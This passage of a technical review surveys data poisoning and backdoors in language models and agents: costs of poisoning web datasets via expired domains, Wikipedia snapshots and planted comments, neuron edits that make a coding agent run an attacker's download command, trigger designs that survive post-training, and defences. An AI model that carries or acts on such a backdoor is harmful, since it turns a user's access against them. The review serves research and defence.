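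Other experiments cannot separate the effect of the poison's share of the data from that of the number of poisoned examples. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoors in agents worked better in larger models. They gave their budget as a share, from 0.1% down to 0.0005%, but all their models trained on 100 billion tokens, so a given share was always the same amount of poison. The lowest share was 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in 250 of Souly's documents.

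### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Stating the attacker's budget as a share of the data implies that clean data dilutes the poison, while stating it as a number of examples implies that clean data makes no difference. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can also make a backdoor stronger.

In their main experiment, they instructed a model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions. It never answered in German. When they instead fine-tuned on the same 5,000 lists mixed with 100,000 that the model had written for other users without the instruction, it answered in German 72% of the time if the question mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

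The longer training does not explain this, because training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero when none were poisoned, 58.7% when 30% were, and zero when all were.

The effect also appeared in an image classifier. Clarke and colleagues took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch and labelled them all as 7. They trained a network on these along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network called 9.8% of them a 7. After they added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

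Their explanation is that a model trained only on poison cannot tell which feature goes with the planted behaviour. In the first experiment, every poisoned example contained both a list of numbers and the name Michael. Training tends to link the behaviour to the lists, which are the more prominent feature, so it does not appear in ordinary conversation. Clean lists without the name show that the lists are not responsible, which leaves the name. A simple statistical model gives the strength of the backdoor as

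$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. With only 100 poisoned examples, the strength is 0.06 even with all that clean data.

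As similar clean data becomes plentiful, the last term of the formula vanishes and only the number of poisoned examples matters. This fits the findings of Souly and colleagues, whose pretraining runs had plenty of clean text. In their fine-tuning runs on Llama, they also paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was refused, so the data always included the contrast between requests with and without the trigger.

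Clean data has this effect only if it resembles the poison. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the model gave no German answers. Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from Google, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, and the formula does not explain this result.

Apart from the image classifier, the experiments covered only the fine-tuning of two small models. Adding clean data weakened the backdoor again once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. Poisoned documents are much rarer than that in pretraining. With batches the size of Pythia's, 250 of them in 260 billion tokens come to about one every 500 batches, so these results do not show that extra clean text would strengthen a backdoor planted in pretraining.

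A developer who tests suspicious examples by training a small model on them alone may see nothing wrong, but the same examples may create a backdoor in a model trained on the full dataset.

### When the share does matter

An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general has to compete with the clean data, like the spammer who tries to change the weight of "winner". Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupted. They compared the models' perplexity on clean text, where a lower value means better predictions. The relative increase Δ approximately followed a power law in the poisoning rate ε:

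$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

In the simplest theory, the exponent *a* is 2. The clean model's parameters are already the best ones for clean text, so the harm from a small shift away from them is proportional to the square of the shift. The shift is proportional to ε, the share of poison, so halving ε would cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and over the course of training, so the share alone does not determine the damage. But under any law of this form with a fixed *C* and *a*, the damage from a fixed number of documents shrinks as the dataset grows.

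The poisoned share of the data may matter for some backdoors too. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human preference data used in post-training. They could not plant a trigger that worked on all harmful requests when they poisoned less than about 5% of that data.

### A proof that one example can be enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor with high probability. Earlier proofs of this kind required the attacker to know all the training data or its exact distribution. Their attacker needs to know only the size of the training set, the learning method and its settings, the maximum length *R* of any input vector, and the range of the model's outputs.

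For a linear classifier, the attacker picks a random direction and places one example far out along it, at a distance *r* from the origin. In data with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every clean example, so clean examples have little influence on how the model treats it. The attack works if

$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \tfrac{4}{C}}\right)$$

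Here *n* is the number of clean examples, τ is a limit on how closely any of them lines up with the chosen direction, and *C* is the weight that training gives to errors. As long as the model gets the poisoned example wrong, that example pulls the model towards the attacker's label, and this pull grows with *r*². The combined pull of the clean examples in the other direction is at most proportional to *nτRr*, so the poisoned example's pull is stronger when *r* is large enough. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the poisoned example to an input.

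The attacker still has a budget, because the single example must be stronger in a larger dataset. If τ and *R* stay the same, a thousand times as many clean examples require *r* to be roughly a thousand times as large. An example that far from all the others would be easy to find, and Peinemann and colleagues say they did not study whether a defender could detect it. The exception is a direction that the clean data does not use at all. Then τ is zero, the condition becomes *r* > 1/√*C*, and the size of the dataset no longer matters. "Quillfern" is such a direction in the spam filter.

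The proof also covers networks made of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, but the attacker must then know a limit on how sharply the network's output can change near the poisoned example. For linear models that predict a number instead of a class, the attacker must be able to query the poisoned model. In experiments on standard datasets, including handwritten digits and spam, the attack succeeded every time with much smaller values of *r* than the proof requires. These results don't transfer directly to language models, because editing a document's words can't make it a thousand times "longer" in this sense.

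### Why learned features make backdoors cheaper

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) asked how strong a trigger must be when the poisoned share is small. They analysed a single artificial neuron that separates two classes of data, each with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The attacker shifts a share π of one class by a distance α in the trigger's direction and relabels it as the other class.

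If the model can use only fixed features of the data, the poison slightly tilts the boundary between the classes. The effect on an input with the trigger depends on πα², where π is the poisoned share of the data and α is the trigger strength, so the strength needed is proportional to π<sup>−1/2</sup>. If the model can learn a new feature, the poison makes it learn one that detects the trigger. The effect then depends on πα⁴, and the strength needed is proportional to π<sup>−1/4</sup>. When the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times stronger in the first case but only about three times stronger in the second. Accuracy on clean data hardly changes in either case.

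The analysis assumes unlimited training data and a feature that already points in the best direction for detecting the trigger. Seddik and Seddik also trained networks on simple image datasets, and the attack worked with weaker triggers on those that learned features, at every poisoning rate tested. Those rates were 1% or more, far higher than in the pretraining runs.

They present the result as a possible mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found, but it does not predict a constant number. If the number of poisoned examples is fixed, increasing the training data from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens would still require a trigger about 2.2 times as strong, compared with 4.7 times for a model with fixed features. Souly's team kept the form of the attack the same at every size, and it is unclear what "strength" would mean for a written trigger.

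## How poisoned data could enter a training set

Poisoning experiments usually start with the poison already in the dataset. When Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues looked at the literature for *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, they found hundreds of papers that assumed an attacker could edit the training data. This earlier work covered how much harm the attacker could do, whether anyone would notice, how to defend against the attack and how to defeat the defence. Carlini's team asked whether an outsider could get anything into a real training set.

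In this threat model, the attacker has little money, no special skill and no inside knowledge. They can change what a small number of web addresses show, but can't add addresses to a dataset or alter the captions of its pictures. Everyone who builds and distributes the dataset is honest.

### Web addresses whose content changes

LAION-5B, a dataset for training image models, covers five billion captioned pictures that would fill several hundred terabytes. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage its maintainers from distributing the pictures, so they publish a list of web addresses and captions instead. Anyone who wants the pictures downloads them from the original websites, where a picture may have changed since the maintainers listed it. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits such changes *split-view poisoning*.

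The simplest version relies on expired domain names. A website's owner rents its domain name, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can register it. An attacker who does so controls every address on that domain, and the index still points there. The attacker doesn't need to know when somebody will download the dataset, because every later download will include whatever the attacker puts at those addresses.

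To find out how much of each dataset was exposed, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed, and as available only if a registrar was offering it for sale. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the pictures in LAION-400M, a 2021 dataset of about 400 million pictures, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces. Some domains hosted many pictures and cost little, so an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year.

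COYO-700M was released during the study, and even on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the earliest domains had expired by then.

### Counting downloads without poisoning anyone

Buying an expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset. To check whether they do, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, the three that hosted the most pictures and three chosen at random. They logged the requests that arrived and answered them only with errors.

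The researchers' six domains received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers that were not downloading a dataset. The researchers counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on their domains, including at least one from each domain, and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests. For CC-3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned pictures, this reduced the monthly count from 2,401 visitors to 64. Most downloaders of another dataset, Conceptual 12M, also requested pictures in the order of its index. That order is random, so a crawler following links would not have reproduced it.

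Over six months the researchers recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In his talk on the study, Carlini said that anyone who had downloaded one of the datasets in that time had "trusted me not to poison you". The count probably misses some downloads, because those spread over several internet addresses don't meet the test. But not everyone who downloads a dataset trains a model on it, and a developer who had saved a copy before the domains changed owners was safe.

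The researchers also tested whether changing only the pictures, and not the captions, could do harm. They trained a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text, on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced some pictures. To make the model label a chosen picture as an apple, for example, they took 1,000 entries whose captions already mentioned apples and whose domains were for sale, and replaced the picture in each with the chosen one.

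They tried this with ten pictures, each with a different wrong label, and succeeded with 60% of them. They also tried to make a safety filter built on CLIP block ten other harmless pictures as sexual content, and succeeded with about 90%. Each attack used 0.00025% of the dataset. Both rates are rough because they come from ten pictures each and a single trained model. The domains with suitable captions could cost up to $1,000 for each set of ten pictures, so the $60 figure does not cover this attack.

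Since the weakness had existed for years, the researchers checked whether anyone had exploited it by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In CC-3M they found one, whose new owner answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022, so a change alone was weak evidence of an attack. The researchers examined a few thousand of its domains, including the 700 with the most altered pictures, and found nothing malicious. The search covered only these two datasets, and it could have missed an attacker who replaced a few pictures on a small domain.

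### Temporary edits and permanent snapshots

An attacker can poison training data from Wikipedia by editing an article just before a snapshot is taken. Developers train on these snapshots, which Wikipedia publishes twice a month, because it doesn't allow crawlers on its live site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a malicious edit that is on the page when the snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues call this attack *frontrunning poisoning*.

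The attack depends on predicting when the snapshot process will reach an article. At the time of the study, snapshots started on published dates and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The researchers' predictions were usually right to within about half an hour. Because the true times were also uncertain, they assumed that an attacker could predict the time to within an hour.

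A malicious edit to Wikipedia fails if it comes after the snapshot or if somebody reverts it first. The researchers made no edits, so they estimated how quickly edits are reverted from 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history, in which about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Accounting for both timing and reversion, they estimated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the English snapshot. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias tended to be more exposed because their snapshots take less time and are easier to predict.

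The 6.5% is more useful as the chance that a single edit succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison, which is how the researchers describe it. To poison that share, the attacker would have to edit every article, and the researchers expect that bans and rate limits would prevent this. At that rate, getting poison into 250 articles would take about 3,850 edits. The researchers lowered the estimate by counting doubtful timings as failures and allowing only one try per article, but raised it by choosing the best timing with hindsight. The estimate also depends on how quickly people undid past edits. A subtle falsehood might last longer than ordinary vandalism, but thousands of similar edits would probably attract attention.

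### Comments on ordinary websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for pretraining language models, while 97% come from Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues therefore studied an attacker who posts comments on ordinary websites and doesn't know which pages a developer will use. This attacker can't guarantee that any particular comment will reach a training set, so the researchers estimated the inclusion probability as a product:

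$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

The first factor is the chance that the attacker can place text on a page. The second is the chance that the text remains after the saved page is converted to plain text, and the third is the chance that it passes the developer's filters.

For the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive from late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. For the other two, they planted comments averaging 37.5 words in their own copies and ran the pages through Dolma 3's extraction software and filters. The table applies their results to 100,000 pages.

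| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The rule-based filters drop pages from blocked websites, pages of unsuitable length and pages with a lot of repetition. The language filters keep English, and the quality filter is a small model that scores the text. Together the three let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, which gives an inclusion probability of 0.13%. (The researchers put it at 0.15% in their introduction.)

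None of these filters checks for poison. They evaluate each page as a whole, so a short comment usually passes or fails with the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Having GPT-4.1 revise the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which had survived filtering, did not significantly raise the survival rate.

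Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them, which would remove many backdoors. Graf's team simulated this step with GPT-4o-mini, using more than 250 pages for each kind of poison. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of the pages, but gibberish used to teach a model to break down survived in only 1.2%. In poison meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful answer survived 70.0% of the time, but the unusual trigger string survived only 6.7% of the time. Rewriting therefore protects much less against propaganda than against a backdoor with an unusual trigger.

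Advertisements also let a stranger place content on other people's pages, but the researchers found no usable way to poison training data through them. More than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl contained no text advertisements. Nearly all the slots were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in sealed frames whose text the crawler could not read. None of the readable text in the slots came from an advertiser.

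### From inclusion probability to number of attempts

An attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the training set, and whose attempts each succeed with probability *p*, needs on average

$$\text{attempts} = \frac{n}{p}$$

Getting 250 poisoned documents into a training set, the number Souly's team used in its experiments, would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting.

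The figure makes the attack look harder than it is in one respect, because it counts attempts on pages taken at random from the crawl, and 96.6% of them have no comments. An attacker who skips those pages has to post only about 6,300 comments.

Other assumptions favour the attacker. The estimate treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, but in the researchers' breakdown of comment systems, only 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already saved, and leaves out the chance that the crawler never visits a page again or that a moderator deletes the comment. The formula also gives only an average. If one spam filter protects thousands of websites, it may block the attacker's comments on all of them.

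The choice of *n* is a more serious problem. Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a planted comment of 37.5 words has about 50, so 250 comments contain far less poison than 250 of those documents. Graf's own training runs are a better guide for this kind of attack. The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 52 billion tokens. The lowest dose of poison was 0.001% of those tokens, which is about 520,000 tokens or roughly 10,000 comments. That dose raised the model's preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 63.7% before post-training.

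Getting 10,000 comments into the dataset would take nearly eight million attempts on random pages, or about 260,000 posted comments. That is on the scale of a commercial spam operation, and much larger than the figure of 190,000 pages suggests. A smaller dose might also have worked, but the researchers didn't test one.

The probability that poisoned data is included also depends on the target. The researchers point out that an attacker could more easily saturate the web in a language with few pages. When developers publish their data sources and filters, as the makers of Dolma 3 do, an attacker can also test poisoned data against those filters in advance.

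### Shared datasets and model checkpoints

Besides collecting data from the web, developers download ready-made datasets for post-training, and they often start from a checkpoint that somebody else trained and uploaded to a public site such as Hugging Face. An attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset on such a site doesn't need a crawler to collect it, because a developer who picks the dataset may take all of it. However, it's uncertain whether any developer will pick it.

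*Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study (Minnich, Eliahu et al., November 2026), describes poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as two ways to get a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. Poisoning an agent is more dangerous than poisoning a chatbot because an agent can act on a planted instruction with whatever access its user has given it.

Code repositories are another source of training data. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites the TrojanPuzzle attack, in which an attacker places misleading examples in repositories so that a coding model trained on them recommends insecure code. Developers also fine-tune agents on recordings of other agents at work. Anyone who controls a website the recorded agent visits can influence what the fine-tuned agent learns, without access to the developer's files.

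Publishing a checkpoint puts an attacker in a much stronger position than publishing data. The attacker chooses all the training data and the training method, and can test the backdoor as often as necessary before releasing the model. The outside firm that trains the model in BadNets is in the same position. The victim may still train the model further, but the attacker no longer has to predict how the backdoor will form.

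A downloaded model can also be dangerous without any backdoor in its behaviour, because its files can hide malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such code from a model that has learned to misbehave when its input contains a trigger. The hidden code is ordinary malware, which security software can look for. When the misbehaviour is learned, the files contain only numbers, and the fault lies in how the model responds to its input.

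### Tampered weights

An attacker who can change a model's weights (its stored parameters) doesn't need poisoned data. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues) demonstrates this with a method called Lazarus. Large models contain many neurons that stay almost inactive on normal input. The researchers rewrote a few of these to activate when a trigger appears in the agent's context. Each rewritten neuron then pushes the model to output one token of a fixed command. Claude Code, a coding agent running the model Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea autonomously in February 2026.

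The researchers edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for agents that work in a computer's command line. They tuned the edit on 23 recorded sessions, some with the trigger and some without. The model then produced the attacker's command in 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the harmless ones. The researchers describe two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, as equally vulnerable, but the edit to Qwen succeeded in 51.0% of its test sessions when they tuned it on 23 recorded sessions, and in 83.7% when they used 2,393.

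These success rates are not evidence about data poisoning, because the Lazarus attacker needs permission to overwrite the model's files, which a data poisoner doesn't have. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that a stolen account, a compromised development pipeline or a breached storage system could provide this access, and that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique. Someone with that much access to a company's systems could do a lot of other damage. Tampering with the weights would appeal mainly to an attacker who wants the damage to go unnoticed, since the edited model behaves normally in standard tests.

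An attacker can upload an edited copy of a popular open model under a new name without breaking into anything, but must then persuade people to download it. Much the same is true of a checkpoint poisoned through training, except that editing a few neurons takes far less computation.

### Provenance and integrity checks

The standard protection against split-view poisoning is a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes completely. The maintainers publish each picture's hash along with its address, and the downloader discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the datasets they had studied. By the time the paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, hashes had been published for six datasets: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts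 of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program used for most of the downloads they had observed.

Checking the hashes discards many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A developer who enforced the check would lose the other 1.8 million, nearly all of which had probably changed for innocent reasons. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can design a poisoned picture to match it. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional, and three large datasets released after the study first came out had none.

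The symposium's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, so it reveals no fundamental flaw. Carlini's team replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection. The reply is convincing about feasibility, since an attacker benefits from a missing safeguard whether or not the safeguard is well known.

Hashes don't help with Wikipedia, where the snapshot itself contains the malicious edit. The researchers suggested visiting the articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so the researchers estimated that this would protect 89.5% of articles from an edit made at a random time. They also suggested delaying each snapshot's release and applying the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors would catch 50% of vandalism with a five-minute delay and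 90% with a one-day delay. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

Poisoned comments are harder to stop with these methods, because the comment is already on the page when the crawler first saves it, so later hash checks will match. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments before extracting the text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare successive crawls to see what visitors have added. Websites could require accounts and limit how fast people can post. Removing all comments would prevent this attack but would also discard genuine discussions, which some developers may want for training.

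A record of where a dataset or model came from can show that nobody has changed it, but not that it was safe to begin with. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, makes this point about signatures, hashes and records of a model's lineage.

A trusted original copy of a model is especially useful for detecting tampered weights. Without one, AI agents that Zeng's team used to build detectors flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints, but also 9.7% of clean ones. If one checkpoint in a thousand had been edited, only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) also presents the edits as detectable by advanced agents. According to Pogorelec, Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it was built from, before deployment and after each update. The comparison can expose an implanted backdoor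 because the backdoor changes a few weights a lot, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes throughout the model. It can't reveal a backdoor that the original model learned from poisoned data, because both copies contain it.

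## Whether a backdoor survives later training and activates in use

The backdoor in the invented spam filter would survive any amount of further training on ordinary mail, because the filter counts each word separately and ordinary mail never contains "quillfern". A neural network uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so training it on something unrelated can weaken or erase a backdoor. An attacker who poisons a language model's pretraining data therefore needs the backdoor to survive the developer's post-training. The trigger must also appear in the finished model's input.

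Post-training often has three stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example answers. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, and training makes attempts that earned a high reward more likely.

### Four behaviours planted in pretraining

Early evidence that backdoors can survive later training came from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models on large amounts of malicious data and found that safety training did not remove the backdoors. An attacker who controls only a small share of the pretraining data has much less influence over the model. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) was the first study to track the effects of poisoned data from pretraining through post-training.

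Zhang's team trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full dataset for OLMo, the open model whose code they used. The poison made up 0.1% of the tokens and imitated conversations between a user and an assistant. Developers use a fixed format, called a *chat template*, to mark who is speaking in a conversation. An attacker would not know the developer's template, so the team wrote the poison in the templates of five other models. They then put every model through clean fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety.

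Three of the four planted behaviours survived later training, meaning only that the poisoned models still differed measurably from clean ones. One trigger made the poisoned models answer in gibberish up to 100% of the time. Another made them repeat the text of their prompt, which might be private. Poisoned models with more than 1 billion parameters leaked more of the prompt this way than clean models did under a handcrafted attack. The third behaviour, which had no trigger, was a preference for one product over another or for a false statement over a true one. The gibberish backdoor also survived at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, but the team did not try such low rates for the other behaviours.

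The fourth backdoor was meant to make the models obey harmful requests. After post-training, the trigger did not make the poisoned models consistently less safe than clean ones. Safety training works directly against this backdoor because it teaches a model to refuse such requests. The trigger still often made the models produce incoherent text. Zhang's team suspect that after so little pretraining the models were too weak to answer a harmful request coherently, and that a more capable model might keep the backdoor.

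### A harmful command in an agent

Most attackers would gain little from making a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous behaviour in agents that work in a computer's command line. When the trigger appears, the agent issues a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. The attacker can replace the program at any time without changing the planted command.

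The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of them poisoned. They assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the model, the clean data or the post-training. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples (nearly half about command-line work), then with preference training on 9,369 pairs of answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks whose results a program could check.

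The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. The *rare string* is a run of characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to put it where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The *ordinary string* is any file path that contains a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers.

They also compared two ways of writing the poison, both with help from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Demonstrations* are dialogues in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. *Declarations* state the rule in ordinary technical prose, such as a changelog or a forum answer. One declaration reads like a note on a routine software fix and mentions in passing that a certain path now sets off the download.

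The researchers ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 prompts that contained the trigger. Their main measure is the percentage of prompts for which the command appeared in at least one of the 32 attempts. They also report the percentage of all attempts that produced it. The table gives both measures for declarations after all post-training. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

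| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 attempts | Single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1 (0.0–3.6) | 0.1 (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0 (0.3–9.4) | 0.4 (0.0–1.1) |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5 (3.8–20.0) | 1.8 (0.2–4.0) |
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1 (0.5–30.6) | 0.7 (0.0–1.7) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9 (24.4–83.5) | 10.9 (1.5–25.7) |
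| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7 (87.9–96.7) | 50.9 (37.2–61.8) |

The attack worked better in larger models on average, but results varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the ordinary string succeeded on 24.4% of prompts in one run and 83.5% in another.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, fine-tuning, made the backdoor activate much more often. With the ordinary string, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the command on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining and 92.0% after fine-tuning. The rate was lower before fine-tuning because the models had not yet learned the format of a conversation. Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed the rate by less than two percentage points.

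The controls link the behaviour to the poison. Clean models never produced the command, even when the trigger was present, and poisoned models never produced it on 300 ordinary command-line requests. When the trigger was removed from the rare-string prompts, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. Poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so those tests would not reveal the backdoor.

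Demonstrations worked far less well than declarations. In the largest models, demonstrations succeeded on 3.2% of prompts with the ordinary string and none with the rare string, while declarations succeeded on 92.7% and 10.5%. Hu and colleagues suggest that dialogues teach the model a way of replying, which clean dialogues later overwrite, while prose teaches it a supposed fact that clean training never corrects. They did not test this explanation, and the declarations were also written in more styles (50, compared with 20 for the demonstrations), which could have contributed to the difference. A filter that looks for chat transcripts in web data would catch the demonstrations but miss the more effective declarations.

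### One attempt or 32

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeds makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. If every prompt had the same chance *p* of success on each attempt, the share of prompts with at least one success would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

A share of 92.7% would then correspond to a *p* of about 8%. The measured single-attempt rate was 50.9%, more than six times as high, so the prompts must have differed in their chance of success. If every prompt had succeeded half the time, practically all of them would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The 7.3% that never did must have had a much lower chance, while many others succeeded on most attempts.

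The rare string shows the same pattern more strongly. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success, about 44% would have succeeded at least once, but only 10.5% did. The successes were concentrated in those prompts, where the model produced the command in roughly 17% of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes this effect for mathematics problems and jailbreaks. Repeated attempts soon succeed on any one prompt with a fair chance of success, but prompts with tiny chances make the average success rate over a whole test set rise much more slowly.

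Hu and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This describes the attacker's position fairly, but the agent would usually encounter the trigger in different requests, not in 32 copies of one request. At the average single-attempt rate, a rare string that reached the agent in 32 unrelated requests would have about a 44% chance of working at least once. The single-attempt rate is therefore more useful, because anyone can combine it with their own estimate of how often the trigger will appear.

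Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model that rarely misbehaves can pass a small test and still misbehave once it handles billions of requests. Their method uses the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast failures among up to a thousand times as many queries.

Repetition also raises the success rate when there is no attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with nothing added to get around its safety training. Between 50% and 100% of the requests counted as successes, depending on the automatic scoring method, while the author informally read the answers and judged the figure to be about 42%. Hu's experiment is less prone to this problem because its scoring checks for a command with one particular web address, which the clean models never produced.

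### When later training removes, keeps or strengthens a backdoor

A backdoor's survival depends partly on whether later training rewards or punishes the planted behaviour. The backdoor that failed in Zhang's experiments made the model obey harmful requests, which safety training punishes. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made the model switch languages, and fine-tuning directly against this behaviour almost eliminated the backdoor. Training did not counter Hu's command in this way, since the clean training data would hardly ever have contained the trigger.

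In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor for harmful requests during fine-tuning. When they poisoned 2% of the 4,500 examples that taught the model to refuse, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time. Subsequent preference training or reinforcement learning on clean data reduced the success rate to nearly zero in models from two families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

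However, some of the backdoor remained. In the smallest model, an attacker who had poisoned only 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) could restore the success rate to nearly 100% by also poisoning 1% of the preference data. Without the poisoned refusal examples, the attacker had to poison 2% of the preference data. An attacker who can reach two stages of training may therefore succeed with an amount of poison that looks harmless when researchers test each stage separately.

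Training on unrelated tasks can also weaken a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who supplies a finished model, which a developer then trains to repair software. A comment in the code made the model send secret login details to the attacker. The backdoor worked every time at first, but clean fine-tuning on 5,000 recordings of an agent at work cut its success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. With 100 test prompts per model, a one-point change is a single prompt, so in this test reinforcement learning neither removed the backdoors nor clearly strengthened them.

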